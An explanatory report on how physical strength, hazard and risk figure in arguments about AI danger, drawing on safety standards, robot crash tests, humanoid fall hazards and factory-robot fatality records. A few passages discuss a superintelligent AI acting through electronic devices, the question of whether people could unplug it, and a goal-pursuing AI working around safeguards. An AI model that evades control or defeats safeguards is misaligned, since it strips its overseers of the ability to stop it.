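# Physical strength, hazard and rhetoric in arguments about AI risk

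## What hazard, risk, strength and rhetoric mean

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on whether the AI has a body and how strong that body is. Some people argue that a machine stronger than a person is dangerous for that reason, and others that an AI without a body cannot hurt anyone. These claims usually support opposite sides, but both assume that physical strength is what makes a machine dangerous. Testing that assumption requires evidence about robots, injuries and software, and care with the word "dangerous", which has several meanings. Safety engineers separated most of these meanings long ago, and their vocabulary applies to AI with a few changes.

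Elon Musk once used the claim about strength in reverse, to reassure people that a robot would be safe because it was weak and slow. In August 2021 he announced a humanoid Tesla robot that would carry 45 pounds, lift 150 and run at five miles an hour, according to Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*. He promised that a person could "run away from it and most likely overpower it", as quoted in SHRM's *Elon Musk unveils 'Tesla bot'*.

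Kyle Munkittrick argued in Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity* that an AI without a body might wreck communications networks but could do little else. He wrote that every story of AI catastrophe presumes that the AI can act on the world beyond computers, and he could not see how it would get hands. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post from April 2023, disputes the same idea, that computers can't hurt us because they have no arms or legs, and calls it a common first reaction. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counters that a superintelligent AI could use any electronic device within reach as fingers.

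### Harm, hazard, exposure and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from *Safety of machinery* (2010), the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general standard for machine designers. It defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A spinning saw blade is a hazard even in an empty workshop, but a hazardous situation begins only when somebody walks in. Exposure describes who is within reach of the hazard, how often and for how long. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

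ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that draft standards, widens the definition of harm to include damage to property and the environment. It divides risk into the severity of harm and its probability. The probability depends on exposure, on whether a hazardous event happens, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm if it does.

Musk's promise mainly concerns those chances of avoidance, since a person who can outrun a robot can escape it. How often the robot will make a bad movement and how many people will be standing beside it are separate matters. A robot that a person could overpower can still drop a 45-pound box on someone's foot. Some people also can't run. ISO/IEC use the term "vulnerable consumer" for people whose age or condition puts them at greater risk, and a low top speed would do little to protect a toddler or a bedridden patient.

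People's exposure to a robot can change while the machine stays the same. If a robot moves from a factory to a family's kitchen, its motors are the same but the family is now within its reach. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* reports that in late 2025 the robot maker Figure AI placed its newest humanoid in homes for testing, and its competitor 1X Technologies began selling one for $20,000.

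ISO tells designers to assume that a hazard will sooner or later cause harm if nobody takes protective measures. It also tells them not to infer a low risk from a short list of accidents, or from none. These rules are cautions for designers, not findings about how often machines hurt people, but they do rule out arguing that a machine must be safe because it has not injured anybody yet. A hazard alone does not make a product unsafe either, because ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable and hold that every product contains hazards and some remaining risk.

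### What can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be?

The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives this example and sums it up in the symbolic equation "risk = hazard / safeguards". More safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

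Their full definition is more exact. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), in which *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick define hazard as the same set without the probabilities, {(*sᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}. This distinction helps sort claims about strong machines. "This robot could crush a skull" gives a scenario and a degree of damage but no probability, so it describes a hazard, perhaps a grave one, but does not specify the risk.

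They also object to the popular formula that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. This difficulty often arises in arguments about AI, because they compare ordinary workplace injuries with human extinction. Keeping probability and damage as separate numbers lets people disagree about one without obscuring the other.

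A scenario with its steps written out is close to what security specialists call a threat model, an explicit account of what would cause a harm, by which steps, and what would have to fail along the way. No list of scenarios is ever complete, as critics of nuclear risk studies stressed. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row to the table of scenarios for everything nobody has thought of, and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Part of the evidence is that none of these unlisted scenarios has happened so far.

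Both sides of the argument about bodiless AI rely on this extra row, but neither puts a number in it or gives a way to estimate one. In Discover, Munkittrick treats the unimagined scenarios as negligible because he could not see how an AI would get hands, though he allowed that this might be a limit on his own vision. Michael Anissimov, the writer he was answering, treats them as the main danger because he thinks people cannot imagine what a superintelligent AI would think of.

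### The OECD's "AI hazard" is an event

Governments have begun to count the harms AI causes and need definitions to do so. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, proposed a set for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. An AI hazard is an event or series of events in which any of these "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

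An engineer would find the second definition odd because the OECD treats a hazard as something that happens. In the machinery standard, a hazard is a source of harm, such as a moving arm, and it is present all day. The OECD counts near misses as AI hazards, whereas ISO would call a near miss an incident that did no harm. Perset and Aranda also place "AI-related risks" under hazards, which combines hazard and risk, two ideas that Kaplan and Garrick took care to separate. In a clarifying note, they also count elements of an AI system's design, training and operating context as hazards, although these are not events.

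Other organisations use "hazard" as the OECD does. A disaster-management glossary from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, gives the Council of Europe's definition of a hazard as a dangerous event or circumstance. Even ISO's workplace safety standard, as given in *Hazard*, a glossary entry from ERA, the EU's railway agency, extends the word to circumstances that could expose people to injury. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, points out that the French word *risque* can mean either hazard or risk. The engineering sense of "hazard", a standing source of harm, suits questions about strength better, since a machine's strength is a standing property.

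The larger difference is in what counts as harm. The machinery standard counts only injury and ill health. Perset and Aranda also include psychological harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Munkittrick claimed that an AI without a body cannot hurt anyone, but granted that a rogue AI might "screw up our communications networks". That concession is consistent with his claim under the machinery standard but contradicts it under the OECD's definition, which would count a serious disruption of those networks as harm.

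Definitions like these are easy to misapply when a strong machine is involved. A former engineer at Figure AI has sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could exert enough force to fracture a human skull. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*, an entry in the organisation's online monitor, classes the case as an AI incident while acknowledging that no harm has occurred. By the OECD's own definitions, an event that has hurt nobody can be a hazard at most. An AI wrote the entry, and the OECD says it does not represent an official view, so it is weak evidence about policy. It is still a clear example of describing a possible injury in terms that suggest it has happened.

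### Capability, control, goals and people within reach

When someone calls a machine dangerous, the word may refer to any of four things.

A machine's physical capability is its force, speed, energy, reach and dexterity. Strength in the everyday sense mostly means force, and researchers can measure how much force injures a person. A machine exerts force through actuators, the parts that turn a signal into movement, such as the motor in a robot's joint. Control is whether the machine does what the people responsible for it intend, and whether they can stop it. A goal here means a purpose that harming people would serve, and either the machine or a person using it may have one. Exposure means that people are within reach.

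These fit the elements of risk fairly well. Capability mostly sets how severe the harm could be, and it also affects whether a victim can escape. Control affects how often hazardous events happen. ISO/IEC's list has no separate entry for goals, understandably, since machines such as lathes don't have them. Goals matter for AI because a system pursuing one may try again after a failure and work around a safeguard, so the hazardous event is no longer a matter of chance.

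Harm does not require all four. An accident can happen without a goal, and a deliberate attack can happen without any loss of control if the machine is obeying its operator.

People who dismiss AI danger often rest their case on just one of the four. Munkittrick denied physical capability. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, relies on control, arguing that people can unplug today's AI because it depends on them around the clock for electricity, hardware and maintenance. Gyges adds that an AI able to handle its own power, parts and construction would be a reason for some worry. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, relies on goals, arguing that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Showing that AI systems have good goals, for example, would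 not show whether anyone could switch off one that had bad goals. Franzen also fears that people will use AI to hurt one another. In that case the goal comes from the user, so the AI's own benevolence helps only if it refuses.

Four ordinary cases show how far the parts can come apart.

A parked crane has enormous capability and no goal, but it can hurt someone without any command from a driver. ISO lists gravity, wind, failed controls and the return of power after a cut among the causes of unexpected start-up. The crane's risk overnight depends on its brakes, the weather and whether anyone is underneath.

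A factory robot's strength hardly matters to someone outside its safety fence. The gate is typically an interlocking guard, which means that the robot's dangerous movements cannot start until the gate is closed, opening the gate triggers a stop, and closing it again does not by itself restart the robot. The fence and gate reduce people's exposure to the hazard without changing the hazard itself. Maintenance workers still have to go inside, and ISO/IEC rank guards below safer design because even good guards can fail and people sometimes bypass them.

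A driverless car is much stronger than a pedestrian, but nobody evaluates one by asking whether a pedestrian could overpower it. It works among people all day, so its safety depends almost entirely on control. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after a software fault caused them to disregard road closure signs, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). The fault did not make the cars any stronger. In engineering terms, the hazard was the moving car, which was a hazard even before the fault. In the OECD's terms, the AI hazard was the car driving past the sign, and it would have been an AI incident if the car had then hit a road worker.

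A chatbot has no actuators, so the machinery standard, which requires a machine to have at least one moving part, does not cover it. That does not prove a chatbot is harmless. The risk standard for medical devices lists incorrect information as a hazard. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, notes that this confuses people because information cannot injure anyone directly. The injury happens when somebody acts on the information. If a screen displays the wrong dose and a nurse injects it, the nurse supplies the physical capability. For a chatbot, "within reach" means anyone who reads its answers and anyone those readers can affect.

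### Rhetoric, true and false

Rhetoric is what a speaker uses to make a claim persuasive, apart from the evidence for it. This report uses the word neutrally, though it is often an insult in everyday speech, because true and false warnings can use the same rhetoric.

Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked him whether reaching into it was risky, he would have answered "Of course not." If a neighbour had shouted at him to keep his hand out or die, the shout would have been a fear appeal, an argument that urges an action by describing a frightening outcome. The shout would sound the same if the mailbox were empty, so someone would have to look inside to find out whether the warning was true. A true warning would help protect him, since Kaplan and Garrick count awareness of a danger among the safeguards against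 it.

Arguments meant to reassure people about AI also use rhetoric. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* introduces the idea of AI wiping out humanity as a persistent trope of science fiction. It is one, but that doesn't affect how likely it is to happen, because film-makers choose disasters for their drama and some of those disasters are possible. The essay also makes arguments that a reader can weigh separately, such as that the same AI which could design a virus could also design vaccines. Images don't always match the argument either. Franzen's article in VentureBeat tells readers not to worry, but it ran below an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives.

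The word "safe" can also mislead, because readers may take it as a promise that there is no risk. ISO/IEC therefore advise drafters to avoid it where it adds no information. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". Similarly, anyone testing the claim that a robot is dangerous must first replace "dangerous" with a description of what the robot could do, to whom, and how likely that is.

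## How much force a machine needs to injure a person

Engineers can measure much of the harm a robot could do to a person. They press and strike volunteers until it hurts, drop cadaver heads onto the ground, and drive robot arms into crash-test dummies. The results suggest that danger depends on more than strength. When a robot hits the head of someone who is free to move, added weight soon stops making much difference, and the robot's speed matters more. Weight and motor strength matter far more when a wall or a table stops the person from moving away.

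### Force, pressure, energy and clamping

Force is how hard a machine pushes, measured in newtons (N). One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, so a knife can cut with a push that would be harmless from a flat palm. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, tells designers to limit both. Padding can spread a blow until the pressure is negligible, but the force may still damage deeper tissue or knock somebody over.

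*From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) reports tests at Fraunhofer in which a pendulum weighing about 16.5 kg struck volunteers' arms and hands at roughly one metre per second. In one trial, the force peaked at 928 N and the pressure at 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. In another, the force peaked at 292 N, less than a third as much, but the pressure peaked at 366 N/cm² and the pain was rated slightly higher, at 4. Two single trials can illustrate this difference but are not enough to measure it.

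Kinetic energy is the energy a moving machine must lose to stop. It equals ½*mv*², so doubling a robot's mass doubles the energy, while doubling its speed quadruples it. In a collision, some of the energy squashes tissue and some pushes the person away. But energy alone is a poor guide to pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, but only the needle causes sharp pain.

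In clamping, the robot traps a body part against something solid. The person cannot recoil, so nearly all the energy that would have pushed them away goes into the tissue. The motors can also keep pushing after the first blow. Stopping the robot may not free the person, because the brakes can hold the robot's arm in place. DGUV therefore requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

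### Contact limits by body region

In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits for industrial robots that may touch people. It has one set of limits for clamping and another for knocks that last less than half a second, because people tolerate more force when it is brief. These are some of the values, which DGUV's guide also prints:

| Body region | Pressure when clamped (N/cm²) | Force when clamped (N) | Force in a brief knock (N) |
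|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 | 65 | no higher allowance |
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | no higher allowance |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 |

These forces are small. The limit for the face is about the weight of a 6.6 kg object. DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that robots never touch people's heads.

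Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 100 volunteers at 29 places on the body to find the pressure at which pain began. The pressure limit for each place is the third quartile of the results, so by the usual definition of a quartile, about three in four volunteers already felt pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a survey of 180 publications, and DGUV says they are below the threshold for even minor injury.

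Later tests suggest that the limits are somewhat too high to prevent pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that volunteers began to feel pain below the ISO values and could bear more than those values, and that very few volunteers had minor bruising. In Behrens and Elkmann's preliminary results, pain at the breastbone began at a clamping force of 60 N, less than half the limit for the chest. In a brief impact, a fingertip tolerated three times the clamping force but a forehead only about 1.3 times, so the specification's standard doubling for such impacts is a rough rule.

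A robot that exceeds a safety limit may therefore hurt someone without injuring them. A news report or lawsuit may mention that a machine exceeded a safety limit, but that limit could be a tenth of the force that breaks a bone.

ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The first part, ISO's *Robotics. Safety requirements* (2025), came out that February. According to Zanella and colleagues, an annex to the second part includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. The larger change is that the word "collaborative" now applies only to an application, which means the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. Manufacturers had sold "collaborative robots" as a type of machine, and some users assumed that these were safe by design and neglected other precautions.

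Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots had raised the problem years earlier in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asking whether an application is acceptable if a "wimpy" robot is handling a knife. The robot's force might be well within the limits while the pressure exceeds them, because the blade concentrates the force on a very small area.

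### The German crash tests

The best-known measurements of robot collisions come from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, began with a 14 kg arm that DLR had developed to work close to people. They drove it into a standard car-crash dummy at the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre, at five speeds between 0.2 and 2 metres per second. They then tested three industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg against a simplified dummy head.

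Researchers scored the robots' blows to the head using the car industry's Head Injury Criterion, which is calculated from how sharply the head accelerates. At 2 m/s, the chance of a serious injury was at most about 0.15% for any of the robots. The 235 kg and 2,350 kg machines scored about the same. The 54 kg robot scored lower than the 14 kg arm because its tool mounting broke away on impact, as the maker intended.

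Speed had a much larger effect. When the heaviest robot's impact speed rose from 2.9 to 3.7 m/s, the estimated chance of a serious injury tripled from 1.2% to 3.6%, although it was still low.

A simple model explains why weight stops mattering. Treat the robot and the head as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the give in skin and bone. The peak force is then

*F* = *v* √(*k* · *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ))

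Here *v* is the speed of impact, *k* the stiffness of the spring, *m*ₕ the mass of the head, and *m*ᵣ the robot's effective mass, meaning the part of its mass that contributes to the impact. If *m*ᵣ is much larger than *m*ₕ, the fraction is almost equal to *m*ₕ, so a heavier robot would barely increase the force. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that 17 kg of effective mass is enough to produce 90% of the greatest possible force. They compare being hit by an infinitely heavy robot at 2 m/s (7.2 km/h, a brisk walk) to walking into a wall at the same speed.

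Researchers also tested the light arm on a human volunteer, at up to 2.7 m/s on the chest and 1.5 m/s on the head, and saw no injury.

A heavy robot can still injure a person at 2 m/s. The car industry designed its criterion to separate deadly crashes from survivable ones, and a survivable blow can break a cheekbone. In worst-case simulations, heavy robots could break most bones of the face at between 0.5 and 1 m/s, although the forehead withstood impacts at up to about 2 m/s. Haddadin and colleagues deliberately assumed very stiff bone, so these figures probably overstate the danger, by up to a factor of two. All the tests used blunt surfaces.

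### Clamping makes mass matter again

A head held in place by something solid behaves as if it had infinite mass. The fraction in the formula then becomes *m*ᵣ, and the force keeps growing with the square root of the robot's effective mass. Haddadin and colleagues simulated this case using their measurements of the same four robots, with each robot striking at 2 m/s and braking as hard as it could.

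| Weight of robot | Force on a clamped upper jaw | Force on a clamped forehead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 1,200 N, fracture | 3,500 N, no fracture |
| 54 kg | 2,200 N, fracture | 6,900 N, fracture |
| 235 kg | 5,100 N, fracture | 16,300 N, fracture |
| 2,350 kg | 23,600 N, fracture | 86,300 N, fracture |

The heaviest robot had an effective mass of 1,870 kg in the direction of the blow, against about 4 kg for the lightest. The square-root rule predicts that it would exert about 22 times the force, and in the simulations it exerted 20 times the force on the jaw and 25 times on the forehead. The model no longer applies once a bone breaks, so the largest simulated forces are more than a real head could withstand. Still, the simulations show that a collision a free-standing person would probably survive could kill someone with their back to a wall. A companion paper, *The Role of the Robot Mass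 and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008), suggests that clamping is a main reason why accidents with industrial robots are so often fatal.

Even the 14 kg arm could injure a trapped person while moving slowly. As a jointed arm straightens, its leverage increases, and just before it is fully straight it can in theory exert an almost unlimited force. An upper jaw breaks at about 660 N, ten times ISO's clamping limit for the face. A rigid version of DLR's arm could exert that force once it was within 27 cm of full extension.

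Software that detected contact and stopped the arm shrank this danger zone to about 2 cm. The same kind of software did not soften a free blow to the head, because the peak of the blow lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and the motors could not take energy out of the arm that quickly. A robot's control system can therefore prevent a slow crushing injury, but it has to limit the arm's speed beforehand to protect against a fast, hard impact.

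Haddadin and colleagues used these results to criticise the 2006 edition of ISO 10218, whose options for letting robots work beside people included a speed limit of 0.25 m/s. They thought this limit was far too strict for blunt contact. They conceded that slow movement gives people time to get out of the way, and that sharp tools might need even lower limits.

### Brooks's three-metre rule

DLR tested arms on fixed bases, but a walking robot can also fall on someone. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks advised people to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size robot that is walking. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992 and once stood too close to one when it fell. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

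His argument starts with how these machines balance. Human legs are springy and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next. Most current humanoids are stiff, and when one begins to tip, powerful motors pump energy into its legs to keep the robot upright. If it recovers, the legs push that energy into the ground. If it falls, the legs are already moving fast, and they hit anyone in their path hard.

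Brooks says that people feel safe beside half-size humanoids and wrongly expect to be as safe beside bigger ones. If every length grows by a factor *s*, the mass grows by *s*³. He concludes that a robot twice the size needs eight times the energy, or more if its legs must be proportionally thicker to carry the weight.

The factor of eight is correct for limbs moving at the same speed, because ½*mv*² is then proportional to mass. Brooks derives it less soundly, by assuming equal acceleration and applying *F* = *ma*, which shows only that the force grows by *s*³. The larger limb also moves *s* times as far, and energy is force multiplied by distance, so with equal acceleration the energy would grow by *s*⁴.

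The energy released when a robot falls over also grows with the fourth power of its size. That energy is *mgh*, where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *h* is the distance its centre of mass drops. Scaling the robot by *s* multiplies its mass by *s*³ and the drop by *s*. Doubling its size therefore gives 16 times the energy, so Brooks's figure of eight understates the increase for a fall. A robot that is 50% bigger releases about 5 times the energy in a fall, but has only 3.4 times the energy when moving at the same speed as the smaller one.

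The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot weighing 176 pounds, or 80 kg, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, stands 1.75 metres tall, according to OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry says Agility CEO*. A robot with that weight and height, and its centre of mass halfway up, would release 80 × 9.8 × 0.875, or about 690 joules (J), if it toppled over. An exact half-size copy would weigh 10 kg, stand 88 cm tall and release about 43 J. The ratio between two real products will differ, because small humanoids are not exact copies of large ones.

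In cadaver tests that Haddadin and colleagues cite, skulls usually did not fracture below 50 J, and impacts above 200 J also damaged blood vessels. A bystander would absorb only part of a falling robot's energy, so the full-size robot's 690 J does not predict a particular injury. But the full-size robot could fracture a skull by delivering less than a tenth of its energy, while the half-size robot could barely do so by delivering all of its energy.

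The falling robot would also be moving faster than the arms in DLR's tests. If it tipped over without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. It would hit a standing adult earlier in the fall, and more slowly, but it could hit a small child or someone lying in bed at close to that speed.

All this supports Brooks's claim that size changes the hazard. But his 3 metres is a rule of thumb, and he gives no figure for how often walking robots fall, so he does not show how large the risk is.

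### Why switching off a walking robot can make it fall

A factory arm bolted to the floor is simple to make safe. When someone presses the emergency stop, the motors lose power and the brakes lock the joints, so the arm is harmless unless it has trapped somebody. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, and without power it may fall on the person who pressed the button.

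Agility Robotics ran into this problem with its robot Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that engineers added a safety controller outside the robot, and that Digit then fell whenever communication between the two failed. They later put a safety computer on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this kind of stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, and only then cuts the power.

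A reader asked Brooks why a robot could not cut its motors once it sensed it was falling. He answered that the limbs would still have their kinetic energy, "like an axe falling on you". The robot would have to prevent the fall.

### Agility's answer and the makers' remedies

A commenter writing on Agility's behalf also replied under Brooks's essay. The commenter wrote that early versions of Digit had fibreglass springs and that its motors now imitate their springiness. The commenter added that separating robots from workers is normal industry practice, so humanoids are not unusual in this, and called 24 months a conservative estimate for a Digit that could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative "until they are not".

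The reply does not really contradict him. Agility puts every Digit it deploys behind barriers, in effect accepting that people should keep their distance. Its next model is supposed to work without barriers, sharing a space with people but staying a safe distance from them, which the company calls cooperative safety. Workers would still not lean on it or hand it things, as a care-home resident might.

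One Agility representative says in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that there are "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", while another says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company has solved the problem. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* gives early 2027 as the target for full commercial release.

Other makers have tried to change how the robot falls or to prevent falls. Neura's founder told the Journal that if its humanoid cannot recover its balance, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. That should keep it from hitting someone a metre away, but it would do little to protect a person holding its arm for support. Dexmate, a Californian company, replaces legs with a heavy wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics. This addresses the hazard more directly, but the robot can no longer climb stairs, which is one of the reasons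 to use legs.

No ISO standard yet covers robots that fall over when they lose power. Agility proposed one, ISO 25785-1, which ISO's *Robotics — Part 1* (2025) lists as a working draft in June 2025. It has since become a committee draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, and Mint reports that the committee expects to publish it by mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, not to homes, although 1X already sells humanoids to households.

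Robots may leave their safety cages before the standard is ready. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in October 2026 that several makers planned to do without cages within 18 months, or by the spring of 2028.

### The claim that Figure's robot could fracture a skull

The lawsuit against Figure AI concerns this kind of force. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says the company fired him only days after he warned of safety risks. Kalil reports in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* that Gruendel's claim that the robots could crack a skull rests on tests of the company's Figure 02 humanoid. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot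 cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door.

Figure denies the claims, says it dismissed him for poor performance and promises to fight the case in court, according to The Rundown Robotics. No later ruling or settlement is known, so the claims remain allegations.

DLR's simulations make the claim about force plausible, but less remarkable than it sounds. A 54 kg industrial robot moving at a fast walking pace could fracture a person's forehead if the head could not move away, and a 14 kg arm could break an upper jaw. Many machines strong enough for useful work could probably do the same. Whether Figure's robot was unusually dangerous depends on how fast it moved near people, whether it could trap them, and how reliably its controls limited its force. The alleged damage to the refrigerator is more directly relevant to the reliability of the controls, because it would mean that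 a robot had applied force that nobody intended.

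## What injury records show about strong machines

Crash tests measure what a robot could do to a person, and injury records add who was within reach, what they were doing and which safeguard was missing. The most complete records cover factory robots. In most of the deaths they record, someone approached a robot to fix something while the robot still had power.

### Robert Williams, Kenji Urada and a die caster

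In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed to the third level of an automated storage area to look into a malfunction. A transfer vehicle, which moved parts to and from the shelves, hit him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* reports that the machine weighed a ton and that his family said it lacked even a warning noise. The machine kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour.

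A jury awarded Williams's estate $10 million against Litton, the company that built the system. Litton later settled without admitting negligence and tried to recover the money from Ford. It alleged that Ford had not sent Williams to the training Litton offered, and had let him in while the lockout was not engaged. A lockout keeps a machine's power off while someone is working on it. The appeals court dismissed the claim on a point of law about who can recover damages from whom, so it never decided whether Litton's account of the lockout was true. The parties argued about design, warnings, training and the lockout, and nobody needed to show that the machine was unusually strong.

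Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died in July 1981 while checking a faulty robot. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, unhooking the safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada jumped over it, so the power stayed on. He then apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. His colleagues did not know how to stop it.

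A death in the United States in July 1984 is documented in much more detail, because investigators from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) visited the factory a month later. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a robot that, about once a minute, took metal castings out of a mould, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press. The operator, a 34-year-old with 15 years' experience, had finished a week's training on the robot three weeks earlier. He went inside the safety rails with an air hose, probably to clear scrap off the floor, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole.

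The robot stalled but kept pushing on the worker's chest. A colleague found him after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Other workers could not move the robot with its hand-held controller, and the manager freed him only after someone fetched a second controller from another robot. The man's heart and breathing had stopped, and he died of brain damage five days later. The coroner saw no signs of crushing, and X-rays showed no damage to bones or organs. The force was too weak to break a rib, but it killed him because it was steady and nobody could turn it off in time.

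Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four in Japan, one of which closely resembles Urada's. All five victims were experienced, had gone in to fix a problem, had bypassed a safety measure, and were hit from behind and pushed against other equipment. In one of the Japanese cases, a worker switched on a welding robot without knowing that a colleague was still beside it.

They suggest that the American operator's own behaviour may have been the main cause of his death, since colleagues had warned him before about going inside. But their description of the site suggests that inadequate guarding was at least as much to blame. The rails had gaps at either end, 32 and 19 inches wide, so he could have walked in. The pole that trapped him was a safety device the company had installed to stop the arm from swinging too far. The company put up a proper fence afterwards.

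### The 41 deaths in the US census

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then checked each case by hand. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. All were in private companies, and 32 were in manufacturing.

| Circumstance | Deaths (of 41) |
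|---|---|
| The robot was fixed in place | 34 |
| The robot hit the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Machinery caught or compressed the person | 25 |
| Someone was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 |
| The account mentions a robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 |
| An object or piece of equipment struck the person | 5 |

The categories overlap, but five times as many deaths came from being caught or compressed as from being struck. This fits the German tests and simulations, in which clamping did far more damage than a free blow.

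The maintenance was often a small job. Of the 24 cases, Layne could identify the type of maintenance in 17, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Cutting and locking off the power for a two-minute job takes longer than the job itself, which may be why people skip it. One worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. Layne's recommendations for traditional robots are to keep people out of the guarded area and to shut down and lock off all power whenever someone has to do non-routine work; they don't include using weaker robots.

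Maintenance may have played a part in more than 24 deaths. The census accounts became longer over the years, and the share mentioning maintenance rose from 8 of 19 in the first half of the period to 16 of 22 in the second. Layne also thinks the keyword search missed some deaths altogether.

An earlier count from the same institute was higher. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that NIOSH researchers had found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. The later study covered two more years but found 20 fewer deaths. Layne excluded cases in which the robot mentioned had played no part in the death, which may explain some of the gap. Robot-related deaths are also hard to count because injury records have had no standard codes for robots, as the CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* points out. Researchers have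 not agreed on what a robot is, either. Sanderson and colleagues called the 1984 death the first publicly documented one in the country, although the verdict in the Williams case had come a year earlier. They defined a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator, so they may not have counted the storage-rack vehicle in that case.

A Japanese count shows failures of control more clearly. Ten people died in accidents with industrial robots in the nine years to 1987, according to the Associated Press' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*. A Labour Ministry official said that six of them died when a robot moved unexpectedly, for example by turning left instead of right. These movements could have been malfunctions or correct movements that the workers had not foreseen. A lockout would prevent both, but better electronics would prevent only the malfunctions.

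### Severed fingers, sprained backs and falls

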